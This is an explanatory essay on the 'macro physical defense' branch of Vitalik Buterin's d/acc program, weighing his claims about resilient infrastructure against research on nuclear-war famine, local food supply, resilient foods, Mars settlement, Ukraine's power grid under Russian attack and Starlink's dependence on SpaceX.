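# Macro physical defense in Vitalik Buterin's d/acc

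## What Buterin means by macro physical defense

Macro physical defense is protection against large-scale physical harm, either by military means such as missile shields or by infrastructure that keeps working after damage. The term comes from Vitalik Buterin, the programmer who co-founded the blockchain Ethereum. *My techno-optimism* (Buterin, 2023) made it one of four branches of d/acc, a program to speed up technologies that protect people without concentrating power. The "acc" is short for acceleration, and the "d" stands for defensive, decentralized, democratic and differential.

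The name d/acc is a response to "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, a movement whose adherents want technology, including AI, to advance as fast as possible. A month before Buterin published, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had released a manifesto in a similar spirit. Buterin shared its warmth toward technology and agreed that delay is harmful. But he disagreed with the accelerationists about direction, because he thought that some technologies improve the world far more reliably than others and that the pursuit of profit alone would not lead people to them. He regarded AI as uniquely dangerous, but he was nearly as worried by the usual remedy, which is to give a small group sweeping power and hope that it behaves well. d/acc is his attempt to deal with risk without such a group.

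The "differential" part is older than the essay. Writers in effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good, had already argued for "differential technology development", meaning that society should speed up technologies that lower risk and hold back those that raise it. Buterin recast this as a question of attack and defense. In his terms, a technology is defense-favoring if it helps people protect themselves more than it helps others attack them. He conceded that this classification is imprecise. Nuclear weapons favor the attacker, but he counted nuclear power as neutral, and the same technology may play different roles at different times. The physicist Michael Nielsen thought Buterin had taken the older idea seriously and carried it further than most. But in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) also argued that if the profit motive steers investment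 wrongly, something about markets has to change, and that Buterin never specified what.

A world that favors defense would have fewer deaths. Buterin argued that it would also have a political benefit, because places that are easy to defend tend to be freer. His main example is Switzerland, where the cantons hold much of the power, referendums settle major decisions and many people could not name the president. He credited this partly to skilful politics and partly to mountains. He made the same case for Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where the anthropologist James C. Scott found societies that had kept out of the reach of states. He contrasted both with the Eurasian steppe, where there was nothing to hide behind. On this view, technology that makes flat countries easier to defend could also make them freer.

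This is weak evidence, because Buterin chose the cases and some mountainous countries, such as Afghanistan under the Taliban, are plainly not liberal. But the program depends only on the weaker claim that people who can protect themselves have less reason to submit to a protector, which seems plausible. Buterin's ideal also combines easy voluntary trade with difficult invasion, as in Switzerland and the island states. For infrastructure, this means that people would keep trading but be able to get by if trade stopped.

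Buterin's work advising Gitcoin Grants gave him another reason for preferring defense. In that scheme, many small donors decide how to divide a pot of money among projects. Donors could signal that a project was good but not that it was harmful, so he proposed letting them pay to take money away from a project. Many participants hated the idea. He concluded that communities find it very hard to decide democratically whom to punish, and that this is why such decisions so often end up with a central board. Defensive technology reduces how often anyone has to make these decisions. For example, a town with its own power supply can keep the lights on before anyone has worked out who cut the line.

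### The four categories

Buterin first split defensive technology into the world of atoms and the world of bits, then divided the world of atoms by scale into micro and macro. Micro physical defense covers biology, and perhaps later nanotechnology. It includes air filtering, vaccines and early detection of epidemics. Macro physical defense covers what people ordinarily mean by "defense", plus resilient physical infrastructure.

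For bits, he instead asked how easily reasonable people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense covers cases where they agree easily, such as someone breaking into a digital wallet. Info defense covers harder cases, such as misinformation, because people disagree about what counts as misinformation. Its tools include Community Notes, the crowd-written corrections on the social network X.

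None of the defenses in the macro category require an attacker to be useful. A storm or a missile can take down the same substation, and a household with solar panels and a battery is better off in either case. This makes the category very broad, which may be part of why Buterin says so little about it specifically.

### Three paragraphs, five claims

The essay ran to about 10,000 words, by the count of Fortune (2023). The section on macro physical defense has fewer than 200, in three short paragraphs. Buterin packed five claims into them:

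1. Resilient infrastructure is the most underrated defensive technology at this scale, more so than missile shields and other military hardware.
2. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from disrupted supply chains, and fewer from the blast and initial radiation.
3. Starlink, the satellite internet service run by the rocket company SpaceX, had been crucial in keeping Ukraine connected during the war, which shows what infrastructure of this kind can do.
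4. Tools that let people live, even comfortably, without long international supply chains carry little risk of helping an attacker.
5. Self-sufficient settlements on other planets would make humanity more resilient, and even if the settlements prove unworkable for now, learning how to live that way could help on Earth.

If hunger and shortages would kill more people than bombs, then a country that spends heavily on interceptors and nothing on keeping people fed has its priorities wrong, and "underrated" is the right word for what it neglects. "Underrated" compares a thing's value with the attention it gets. Buterin could therefore be right even if a missile shield might save more lives than a stock of batteries in a particular war, provided that governments already pay for shields and ignore the batteries.

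"Supply chain disruption" is also a loose term. It could mean that ships and trucks stop moving food that exists, or it could stretch to cover nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the climate, so that much of the food would never grow. A village that doesn't depend on imports would be well placed if transport stopped, but possibly no better off than its neighbors in a nuclear winter.

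Buterin made the claim about offense for a different reason, because he wanted to accelerate only protective technology and needed some assurance that water purifiers and solar panels would not become weapons. That assurance is easy to give for those two examples but harder to give for Starlink, his one concrete case, because soldiers can use a satellite link as readily as a hospital can.

### "The Starlink of electricity"

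In a 2024 interview with Rob Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, an organization that gives advice on high-impact careers, Buterin described the resilience half of the category as "survival and resilience technologies". His model was Starlink, which keeps people online with much less physical infrastructure around them. He asked whether someone could build "the Starlink of electricity", meaning independent solar power for every home and village. He also asked for a "Starlink of food", a much stronger capacity to grow food independently, and wondered whether vaccine production could become similarly independent. Later he imagined a bio-printer in every village that could make vaccines.

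He posed these as questions and offered no designs or costs. The analogy also obscures the difference between running something independently and making it independently. A Starlink terminal frees its user from local cables and towers, but the service still needs satellites, rockets to launch replacements and a company to operate it. A solar panel can run for decades after the factory that made it has closed, so a village can import panels once and have its own power for a long time. But food has to be produced again every season, usually with seed, fuel and fertilizer from elsewhere, so the "Starlink of food" looks much harder to achieve.

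In his essay, Buterin called it "likely" that most deaths in a nuclear war would come from supply-chain disruption. He later made a stronger claim to Wiblin, saying that "basically everyone agrees" on this for a serious nuclear war, but he gave no source.

He also explained why he puts little weight on military technology, though most people would expect to find it under this heading. He acknowledged that it works, noting that Ukraine had almost no navy and still destroyed about a quarter of Russia's Black Sea Fleet at low cost. He said one could imagine spreading that capability until every island was impossible to attack. But he worried about how such work would end up being used. An engineer may take it up because of the war in Ukraine, with a clear view of who is in the right, and a year later "something completely different is happening in Gaza". He was very skeptical of picking one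 country and trusting it to stay both good and dominant.

This continues a complaint from the 2023 essay, where he had asked whether e/acc's enthusiasm for weapons required being "an America maximalist", someone who bets everything on one government's future conduct. He objects to relying on the owner's character, so the objection would hold even for a weapon that nobody had yet misused. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) gives the program a matching rule, which is to build technology that keeps people safe "without assuming that 'the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge'". A battery in a cellar keeps people safe more or less whoever governs, but interceptors do so only if the ministry that controls them can be trusted, at least where the same ministry can attack while they shield it from retaliation.

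Summing up the four categories afterwards, Wiblin described macro physical defense as "classic defence" and suggested that they had less to say about it because it was a bigger existing topic. That description fits armies and missile shields but fits poorly with village solar power and local food, which were the part Buterin cared about. By then, the conversation had spent about 15 minutes on disease.

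### What he has added since

In January 2025, a little over a year after the first essay, Buterin published a follow-up. He now thought that defense alone does not make the world great, and that people also need some idea of what to do with their safety. So he added an axis from "survive" to "thrive" to his chart of the four categories, and observed that the tools at one end are often closely related to the tools at the other. Most of his examples came from medicine and software. His one example for physical resilience was solar power and batteries, which he wrote can drive clean economic growth and are also "amazing for decentralization and physical resilience".

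Though only a single sentence, it partly addresses the gap that Nielsen had found. People who buy panels to lower their electricity bills also get some protection against a blackout, and nobody has to persuade them to prepare for a war. It is less clear how far this applies beyond electricity, since a year's reserve of grain earns its owner very little in a good year. Buterin's funding proposals in the 2025 essay are for public goods, which are projects that benefit many people but have no obvious business model, and above all for open-source work. It is not obvious how a village could use these proposals to buy batteries.

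The rest of the follow-up shows how little the category had developed. Buterin opened with a list of the year's progress, none of it in macro physical defense: open-source vaccines, recognition of the value of clean indoor air, Community Notes, prediction markets, cryptographic proofs in government identity systems, and imaging tools for medicine and brain-computer interfaces. When he went through the ways an AI might take over the world, he matched them with cyber, bio and info defense, but not macro physical defense.

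Bio defense started with much more money than macro physical defense. In 2021 Buterin gave away much of his holding of Shiba Inu, a cryptocurrency he had been given without asking for it. He told 80,000 Hours that an Indian relief group converted its share into about $470 million. Part of that money went to Balvi, a fund for open-source work on COVID and other airborne diseases. He has described no comparable fund for power or food.

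Physical resilience was one of seven themes that the organizers, including Buterin, listed on the planning page for *d/acc Discovery Day*, a one-day event held on 14 November 2024 in Bangkok at Devcon, the Ethereum developers' conference. The other themes included pandemic prevention, neurotechnology and decentralized AI. The description of Buterin's ten-minute opening talk, *The d/acc Vision* (Buterin, 2024), lists physical resilience last. At the planning stage, the organizers had confirmed four speakers by name besides Buterin, and they came from a prediction market, a computer-networking company, Community Notes and an AI company. Buterin later wrote that the day had speakers from every pillar of d/acc, including the physical one.

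Buterin does not seem to have taken the subject further in later statements. In a post of 3 March 2026 he called for "sanctuary technologies", tools that stay robust under outside pressure. His examples, as reported by Live Bitcoin News, were Starlink, AI models that run on one's own computer, the messaging app Signal and Community Notes. They did not include power or food. A writer at Blockchain Commons, a group that works on digital infrastructure, objected that Starlink belongs to a single corporation and so is liberating only as long as its owner allows. The objection is fair by Buterin's own standard of decentralization, and it applies to the example he has used since 2023.

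"Sanctuary technology" was also a theme of a May 2026 interview, *Vitalik Buterin on Human Agency in the AI Era* (Buterin, Dew and Pande, 2026), but its published summary does not mention physical infrastructure. On 28 November, Buterin returned to the risks of AI in *Contra Scott on SURA* (Buterin, 2026), part of a dispute with the blogger Scott Alexander over whether safety-minded companies should race to build AI first. He wrote that AI will very soon bring "massive cybersecurity, physical security, political and biosecurity challenges", for which society's infrastructure will need much more time. He did not elaborate on physical security before turning to his argument with Alexander.

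## Food and independence from long supply chains

The best-known estimates of famine after a nuclear war are mostly about harvests that fail in a nuclear winter, while Buterin's claim about supply chains and nuclear war sounds like one about lost trade. Without trade, people would lose imported food, and farmers would also run out of the fertilizer, fuel and spare parts that their yields depend on. Farming without imports is a remedy for those losses. But a town whose own fields fail needs food from somewhere else, and may survive only if a long supply chain can deliver it.

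### How many people would starve

A team led from Rutgers University published the standard estimate in the journal *Nature Food* in 2022. The researchers modeled six wars, five of them between India and Pakistan and the largest between the United States, its allies and Russia. They assigned each war an amount of soot that would reach the stratosphere, the stable layer of air above the weather. A climate model turned the soot into changes in temperature, rain and sunlight, and crop and fishery models turned those changes into harvests and catches. The researchers then worked out how many calories each country would have in the second year, once it had eaten its stores. Four of the six wars came out as follows:

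| Weapons used | Soot (million tonnes) | Killed directly | Without food at the end of year two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 27 million | 255 million |
| 250 | 16 | 52 million | 926 million |
| 500 | 47 | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 4,400 | 150 | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

In all six scenarios, hunger threatens at least nine times as many people as the explosions kill. With 5 million tonnes of soot, calories from the main crops fall by an average of 7% over the first five years, which would be a bigger drop than any since records began in 1961. With 150 million tonnes, they fall by about 90%, and cropland cools by nearly 15°C.

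These numbers support the view that most victims would starve, but they don't establish that broken supply chains would be the cause. The researchers assumed that all international trade in food stops, that people eat half of the grain now grown for animals, and that each country gives a survival ration to as many people as it can and nothing to the rest. They also repeated the calculation without a war, keeping the harvests of 2010 and removing only the trade. Domestic food could then support 94.8% of the 6.7 billion people in the study, leaving about 350 million without food. That is far fewer than the 5.3 billion in the largest war, so most of the hunger in that war comes from the dimmed sunlight.

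Trade matters much more in the middle of the range. With 47 million tonnes of soot, the world could still grow enough for everybody if people ate all the crops now used as feed, wasted no food at home and shared food equally across borders. Without trade, 2.5 billion people would have nothing to eat, and many of them would die because supply chains failed to bring them food that existed elsewhere. But the remedy is to keep trade going, since self-sufficiency would do little for a village under the soot. With 150 million tonnes, even equal sharing would not feed everybody, because the world's food calories would drop by more than 70% after people had eaten the feed crops and stopped wasting food at home.

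The estimate omits several factors that would raise the toll, including shortages of fuel and fertilizer, wrecked infrastructure and radioactive contamination. It also omits some that would lower it, such as farmers switching to hardier crops. It therefore accounts for almost none of the loss of farm inputs, a large part of what "supply chain disruption" would ordinarily mean.

### How much soot would rise

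The death estimates depend heavily on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, and nobody has measured this for a burning modern city. The closest evidence comes from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020. Their smoke rose into the stratosphere, absorbed sunlight, climbed further as it warmed and stayed up for months. The Rutgers team took this as support for the mechanism in its model, which seems fair. But a forest burns differently from a city, and those fires put up at most 20,000 tonnes of soot, 250 times less than the smallest of the six wars.

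For nuclear explosions to cause a cold summer, the flash has to ignite enough material, the fires have to merge and burn intensely, the smoke has to contain enough black soot, and the heat has to carry that soot into the stratosphere, where it can stay for years. Rain soon washes soot out of the lower atmosphere. Each step is uncertain. The blast that follows the flash may put out some fires and start others in the rubble, and the cities that burned in the past may be poor guides to how modern ones would burn.

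In 2021 the US Congress asked for an independent review, which became the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did not run its own models or give a death toll. It found relatively large uncertainty about the fires and their emissions, and about human behavior. It also criticized many earlier modelers' simple assumptions about how high the smoke would rise, and called for modeling groups to run the same scenarios and compare results.

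Some of the committee's other advice would probably lower the highest estimates. Its large-scale scenario has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as the largest Rutgers war. It thought a country would more likely use about half of its arsenal than all of it, and it wanted modelers to include a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets, since cities supply most of the fuel for soot. At the launch, the presenters urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases and more on the range of possible outcomes, according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*. The committee did not reject nuclear winter, however, and it noted that an actual war could involve more or fewer weapons than its scenarios. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided.

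Buterin's claim would fail in the Rutgers scenarios only if the hunger figures were at least nine times too high, which is possible given the uncertainty about soot. If almost no soot reached the stratosphere in the largest war, the explosions would still kill about 360 million people, and a complete halt to food trade would leave about 350 million unfed. A complete halt is also less likely when harvests are good, because exporters have less reason to hoard. The claim would then depend on what happens to farming when fertilizer and fuel run out. Buterin's original "likely" therefore seems reasonable if it covers hunger from every cause, but his later remark that basically everyone agrees was too strong.

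### Losing inputs and losing sunlight

Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) estimated in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* how the loss of inputs alone would affect crop yields. They assumed a worldwide failure of electricity grids, whether from high-altitude nuclear explosions, a solar storm, cyberattacks or a pandemic that keeps people from work. They divided the world's farmland into small cells and fitted a statistical model relating each cell's yield to its fertilizer, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. Then they reduced the inputs in the model and recalculated the yields.

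In the first year, farmers still have enough diesel to run their machines, but only about a tenth of the usual fertilizer and pesticide, and no electric pumps for irrigation. Yields fall by 15% for soybeans, 30% for corn, 32% for rice and 37% for wheat. From the second year, when the stocks are gone and animals pull the plows, the losses grow to between 35% and 48%. Africa loses the least, because many of its farmers already use few industrial inputs, while parts of Central Europe lose up to 75%.

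The method infers the effect of removing inputs by comparing places that already use more or less of them, which is an obvious weakness. For rice, it oddly predicts that yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides. The researchers also thought they had probably underestimated the losses, since they had no good data on improved crop varieties. Still, a loss of roughly 40% is a plausible working figure, far smaller than the 90% loss in the worst nuclear winter scenario.

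An invented example shows how the two kinds of loss combine. A region grows 110% of the calories its people need. Losing inputs cuts its yields by 40%, which leaves 66%. Dimmed sunlight then halves the harvest again, to 33%. Suppose that the region also grows animal feed worth another 40% of its people's needs, that the feed crops suffer the same losses, and that it starts with six months of food in store. Ignoring the meat and milk it gives up, the result is:

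| | Harvest (% of needs) | Store lasts | Harvest plus feed (% of needs) | Store lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 110 | no gap to fill | 150 | no gap to fill |
| Inputs lost | 66 | 18 months | 90 | 5 years |
| Inputs lost and sunlight dimmed | 33 | 9 months | 45 | 11 months |

If the region loses only its inputs and is willing to slaughter most of its animals, it has about five years to find another source of fertilizer. If the sky also darkens, its food stores run out in less than a year. In the Rutgers simulations, the cold lasts about a decade and is worst in the first few years. Even with skilled farmers, the region would need food from a place where crops still grow.

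Giving animal feed to people makes a big difference only where farmers grow a lot of it. In the Rutgers results for 16 million tonnes of soot, the United States loses 46% of its food calories if farmers keep feeding their animals as before, but less than 1% if half of the feed goes to people. India gains only about five percentage points from the same change, and North Korea loses 89% either way. With 150 million tonnes, the United States loses about 99% whatever it does with the feed, because there is hardly any to divert.

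### How local food can be

Even in normal weather, most people could not rely on nearby farms for the crops they eat. FoodNavigator's *COVID-19 and self-sufficiency* (2020) covered a study in which Pekka Kinnunen and colleagues calculated the shortest distance that food could travel. They divided the world into squares about 50 kilometers across, compared production with demand for six types of crop, and used an optimization program to assign each surplus to the nearest places that needed it. Depending on the crop, only 11% to 28% of people could meet their demand from within 100 kilometers, and 26% to 64% would need food from more than 1,000 kilometers away.

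These are minimum distances, and real trade routes are often longer. In an emergency, though, people could change what they eat. Someone in a rice-growing area who normally eats bread counts in the study as dependent on distant wheat, but could presumably live on rice. The researchers also tested a version in which any of the six crops could meet the demand, but much of the world still formed one large connected area. Better yields would bring food closer to people, particularly in Africa and Asia, but would change little in Europe.

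Kinnunen told FoodNavigator that storage may matter more than local supply in the short term, because harvests in many places are seasonal. A town surrounded by wheat can still go hungry in spring if it sold its last crop in autumn. This complicates plans to protect people mainly by moving farms closer to them.

Countries come closer than towns to feeding themselves, but nearly all fall short in some food groups. *Gap between national food production and food-based dietary guidance* (Stehl, Vonderschmidt and colleagues, 2025) compared what 186 countries produced in 2020 with a recommended diet of seven food groups. Only Guyana produced enough of all seven. China and Vietnam produced enough of six, and more than a third of countries produced enough of two or fewer. Only 24% grew enough vegetables, and 45% grew enough starchy staples such as grain and potatoes.

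This seems hard to reconcile with the Rutgers finding that about 95% of people could live on domestic food. Much of the difference comes from the standards used. Stehl and colleagues assessed whether countries could supply a healthy diet, while the Rutgers study assessed whether they could supply enough calories for survival if food were shared as efficiently as possible. Stehl and colleagues also acknowledge that a country could grow more than it did in 2020, since cheap imports give farmers little reason to increase production. The survival standard is more relevant to a war, but people would reasonably want more than that during a year-long interruption of trade.

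The most detailed local plan is for Palmerston North, a New Zealand city of 91,800 people, close to the median size for the world's cities. In *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*, Boyd and Wilson (2025) used aerial images to measure the open ground on a random sample of 96 house lots, and found an average of 150 square meters per lot. Adding a similar estimate for parks, school grounds and golf courses brought the city's total to 7.3 square kilometers. They found that the crops that would supply one person's energy and protein from the least land were peas in city gardens, at 292 square meters, and potatoes on commercial farms, at 156.

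If residents planted three-quarters of the available ground with peas, they could feed 20.4% of the city. Feeding everyone else would take at least 1,140 hectares of potatoes just outside the city, plus 110 hectares of canola to make fuel for the tractors. Together, these crops would need a little over a third as much land as the built-up area covers, which is encouraging for a city with farmland around it. But gardens would only be a useful supplement, since nearly four-fifths of the people would depend on mechanized farms and a fuel refinery.

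Nuclear winter makes the plan much harder. With 150 million tonnes of soot and less efficient, frost-resistant crops, gardens could feed only 3.2% of residents, and the city would need nearly 6,300 hectares of farmland and about 1,500 more for fuel. New Zealand is also one of the best places to be in that scenario, with yields falling by 61% while American food production almost disappears. Boyd and Wilson assumed that electricity and piped water would continue, and cautioned that fertilizer and seed could run short. Their result is of very little use for a dense city with apartment towers and no farms nearby.

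Stehl and colleagues have similar worries but conclude instead that countries should buy from more places. Many countries that grow less than half of their vegetables get most of their imports from a single supplier, and some West African countries import 70% of their rice. The researchers cite the six-day blockage of the Suez Canal in 2021 as an example of the shocks that such dependence exposes countries to. Trade within large world regions would make countries self-sufficient in 1.43 more food groups on average.

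For most disruptions, diversifying suppliers seems safer than self-sufficiency, because a country that grows all its food at home can lose everything to one drought. But diversification works only if the suppliers don't fail together. In a nuclear winter, northern exporters would lose their harvests at the same time, so an importer with ten northern suppliers would be hardly safer than one with two. Stored grain and a standing arrangement with growers in the tropics or the Southern Hemisphere would protect it better. Those growers would still have to be willing to sell, though, and the Rutgers team expected that exporters would not be.

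### Foods for a dark year

Buterin asked for a "Starlink of food" in his 80,000 Hours interview. The most developed version comes from David Denkenberger, a mechanical engineer, and the research group Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED). They look for foods that producers could scale up quickly after a catastrophe, including ones that need little or no sunlight. Seaweed tolerates low light and grows fast. Some bacteria live on methane or hydrogen, and manufacturers can turn them into a protein-rich powder. Paper mills and breweries could convert wood and crop waste into edible sugar. Simple greenhouses and hardier crops would help where some farming is still possible.

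These foods would have to be produced quickly, because stored food would last for months and the cold for years. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios*, which works out balanced diets from such foods, puts substantial seaweed production at about six months after the disaster and protein from bacteria at about a year. That might be soon enough if governments rationed the food they had. The Rutgers team agreed that these foods could save lives if the production systems were already operating, but doubted that people could make all the changes in time for the second year.

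There is little practical evidence for the plan, which would have to work the first time. Seaweed is a normal food in many countries, and stores sell Quorn, a meat substitute made from a fungus. But the 2012 seaweed harvest of 3 million dry tonnes amounts to about one gram a day for each person on Earth, so the plan depends on an expansion that nobody has attempted. In *Resilience to Global Catastrophes*, a talk at the same Devcon conference that hosted Buterin's d/acc day, Denkenberger and Yesh (2024) told Ethereum developers that little work had been done on resilience to nuclear war and extreme pandemics. They included pilots of the technologies in a list of low-cost preparations they wanted. They also suggested a "resilience DAO", a fund or organization that its members would run through a blockchain, which would be one way to fund work that earns nothing in years without a catastrophe.

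People might also refuse to eat the resulting food. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of New Zealand, suggests feeding the unpopular protein to chickens and eating the eggs. This wastes some of the food, but it could be useful while people get used to eating the protein directly.

ALLFED's own researchers raise a more serious objection. Moersdorf and colleagues, including Denkenberger, point out that most measures for making food supplies resilient either need working industry or assume that only part of the world's food production is disrupted. A bacterial protein plant needs electricity, gas, steel tanks and trained staff, and a converted paper mill needs trucks to bring the wood. If the grid fails, production of these foods mostly stops, and people have to return to older ways of farming, which need sunlight. A large nuclear war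 could therefore cut off both trade, which local farming is meant to replace, and the sunlight that factory food is meant to do without.

The factories also fit poorly with the village independence that Buterin described. Seaweed farms and greenhouses can be small, but a village can't run a paper mill. A country that prepared well for nuclear winter would probably depend on a few large plants and on someone to decide who gets the food they make. Avoiding mass starvation may justify that dependence, but it gives up some of the decentralization that is supposed to distinguish d/acc from other programs.

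### Mars

A settlement on Mars that could survive without Earth would have to solve all of these problems at once and supply its own air. Elon Musk has suggested that a million people might be enough for a self-sustaining civilization there. The population has to be large mainly because of industry. A few hundred people might keep a farm going, but the settlers would also need medicines, pressure seals, electronics and pumps, the machines that make them, and the parts for those machines. Russia, with more than 140 million people, has struggled to replace the foreign chips and machine parts that sanctions cut off. A million looks optimistic with anything like present technology. Automation could reduce the number of workers, but the settlers would then have to manufacture robots and computers too.

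Until settlers on Mars could make nearly everything themselves, they would depend on the longest supply chain ever built. If a catastrophe stopped launches from Earth, they would die too once their spare parts ran out. A Mars settlement might therefore serve as insurance in a later century, but it would offer little protection against a war in the next few decades.

Buterin's fallback argument, that learning to live this way could help on Earth, is stronger. Denkenberger discusses the overlap between catastrophe foods and space technology in 80,000 Hours' *Rebuilding after apocalypse*. A crew with weak sunlight and no fertile soil has much the same problem as a country under a cloud of soot, and bacteria that live on hydrogen, grown in tanks, might help feed both. But space engineers design for a handful of people and care much more about weight than cost, while a country in a famine needs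 cheap food for millions and can use heavy tanks. Researchers could build tanks for use on Earth now, without waiting for a mission to Mars.

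## Electricity and communications under attack

Buterin uses Ukraine as his example of resilient infrastructure, though the war has strained its electricity supply far more than its communications. Russia has attacked the power system every winter since 2022, while Ukrainians have built solar roofs, small gas plants and batteries. Ukraine is therefore the closest thing to a test of the "Starlink of electricity" that Buterin asked for.

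### One large plant or 200 small ones

Distributed generation means making electricity in many small sources near its users. The main military argument for it is that an attacker has to destroy more targets to cut the supply. If a region gets 1,000 megawatts (MW) from a single power plant, one accurate missile can cut off all of it. If the region instead has 200 units of 5 MW, scattered over many towns, the same missile cuts off 0.5%, and an attacker has to destroy 100 units to halve the supply.

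The argument assumes that the units fail separately, but in practice they may have a lot in common. Suppose that all 200 burn gas from one pipeline, run the same control software and reach their customers through four substations, with 50 units behind each:

| What the attacker disables | Supply lost |
|---|---|
| The single large plant | 100% |
| One small unit | 0.5% |
| One substation | 25% |
| The gas pipeline | 100% |
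| The control software | up to 100% |

Some units behind a dead substation could still supply their own street by running as an "island", separate from the main grid, but many can't. A typical rooftop solar system switches off when the grid fails so that it doesn't electrify lines that repair crews are working on. It needs extra equipment to keep running without the grid.

Relying on the same spare parts creates a slower form of the same weakness, because units that all need the same pump will stop working one by one if nobody can get it. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, recommends standard equipment and stockpiles in *Energy System Resilience*, its 2026 report on the lessons of Ukraine. Standard parts make repairs faster, but they also make one flaw more likely to disable everything. The IEA also warns that a dispersed system gives hackers thousands of possible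 ways in.

### Ukraine's grid after four winters

Ukraine began the war with plenty of spare generating capacity. The IEA estimated in October 2025 that before 2022 the country had about 38 gigawatts (GW) of plants that operators could turn on when needed. That is about twice the demand of January 2026, although demand has also fallen because the war has closed many factories. The spare capacity was a legacy of the highly centralized Soviet system. Some of Ukraine's early resilience therefore came from having more large plants than it needed, rather than from dispersion.

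Russia's seizure of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in 2022 deprived Ukraine of 6 GW of generating capacity, according to Green Deal Ukraina's *Electricity and gas supply in Ukraine winter 2025/26*. In the first winter, Russia aimed mainly at high-voltage substations, whose large transformers are built to order and take a long time to arrive. It turned to power stations in 2024, and Ukraine lost 9 GW that year. *战火中遭受重创的乌克兰能源设施及其教训*, a 2026 article in the Chinese energy newsletter 全说能源, reports that by 2025 Russia had destroyed or badly damaged more than 80% of prewar thermal capacity. The IEA cites an official count of 4,500 attacks on energy infrastructure in 2025, with 1,800 missiles and 50,000 drones. Households went without power for 1,951 hours, more than a fifth of the year.

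Repair crews had returned an estimated 17.6 GW to service before the winter of 2025–2026. By mid-January only about 11 GW was available, while demand was 18 GW, and parts of Ukraine, including Kyiv, had no power for 17 hours or more a day. The energy minister said the country came out of the winter with less than 10 GW, according to *Ukraine’s Energy System Survived Winter, but the Political Risks Are Still Ahead*. Imports from the European Union could add up to 2 GW.

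The current winter has started badly too. Helme (2026) reported in *Russia keeps striking Ukraine’s energy system* that Ukraine's plans for winter resilience were only 47% complete on 1 September. According to *The War on the Grid* (Global Rift, 2026), strikes on 13 October damaged 26 energy sites and left at least 600,000 people without power. Two days later, the head of Ukrenergo, the national grid operator, advised businesses and households to get their own sources of power.

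Small units have survived the attacks much better than large ones. Russia has damaged or destroyed more than half of Ukraine's centralized generating capacity but only 7% of its distributed capacity, according to IEA figures quoted in New Energy World, a trade magazine. Small units are also quicker to repair. But part of the difference probably reflects Russia's choice of targets. A planner with a limited number of missiles will fire at large plants while any remain, and could turn to small ones if the country came to depend on them. That would take many more weapons, but 50,000 drones a year is a large supply, and one drone could probably wreck a 5 MW unit. The 7% figure presumably also excludes undamaged units that had no fuel or no connection.

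By early 2026, Ukraine had added an estimated 1.5 GW of rooftop solar since the invasion. Officials also reported 762 MW of new gas-fired capacity, according to the Razumkov Centre (2026), a Kyiv think tank. Households have the most distributed installations, typically solar systems of 5 to 30 kW, according to the Ministry of Energy of Ukraine's *Ukraine's Energy Sector in 2025* (2026).

These additions have kept some essential services going. In the city of Zhytomyr, a hospital uses solar panels and 30 kWh batteries to run its intensive care unit and surgical department for several hours during blackouts. In 2025 the energy company DTEK and the storage company Fluence built a battery system across six sites that can supply 200 MW for two hours. The IEA says this is enough for 600,000 homes. That is about 333 watts per home, which would run lights, a refrigerator and an internet router but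 not electric heating.

Rooftop solar produces least in winter, when Ukraine needs electricity most. A panel there averages roughly 4% of its rated output in December, so 1.5 GW of panels would supply about 60 MW, less than 1% of January's 7 GW shortfall. The new gas plants can run day and night, but all 762 MW would cover only about a ninth of the shortfall, and Russia attacks the gas system as well. Ukraine still depends heavily on nine reactors at three nuclear plants, with a total capacity of about 7.5 GW. Russia can bomb the substations that connect these reactors to the grid, even though it can't bomb the reactors themselves as freely as coal plants.

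Diesel generators work in any season, but they need their own long supply chain. Strikes on refineries and storage terminals caused critical fuel shortages in 2022. In November, Гринишина (2026) asked in *Иллюзия энергостойкости*, an article in the Ukrainian magazine Focus, whether water utilities and boiler houses had enough generators and why the government's winter plan called for extra diesel.

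Dispersed power has protected particular services in Ukraine much better than it has protected the country's supply as a whole. It has not made every home comfortably independent, but a few hours of power in an operating room can matter more than a day of it in an office. Large plants still rely mainly on military protection, and air defense remains the best way to protect energy infrastructure, according to the IEA's *Ukraine's Energy Security* (2025). Resilient infrastructure may still be more underrated than military defense, as Buterin claimed, but Ukraine could not have substituted one for the other.

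### Starlink and its owner

On the morning of the 2022 invasion, a cyberattack badly disrupted Ukraine's communications. A few days later, the minister for digital transformation publicly asked Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, for Starlink. Musk announced about 12 hours later that the service was active, according to the CSIS think-tank report *Bridging the Gap*. By the time Inkstick published *With Starlink, Ukraine Is Making Space a Defensive Domain*, Ukraine had received some 25,000 terminals, and both soldiers and civilians were using them.

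No repair crew could have restored cables across a country that quickly, so Buterin was right that Starlink was very valuable. But a terminal needs roughly 50 to 100 watts of electricity, and CSIS points out that blackouts still interrupt Ukraine's connections. To stay online during a blackout, a village needs a battery as well as a dish.

Starlink users also depend on SpaceX. In July 2025, Reuters reported that Musk had ordered an engineer to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine, including the Kherson region, during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022. Reuters cited three people familiar with the order and reported that at least 100 terminals lost their connection. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. If the report is accurate, one order disconnected terminals that Russia would have had to find and destroy individually.

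On 24 July 2025, Starlink failed around the world for about two and a half hours. The company blamed the internal software that runs its core network. The satellites and terminals were still in place, but they were useless without that software.

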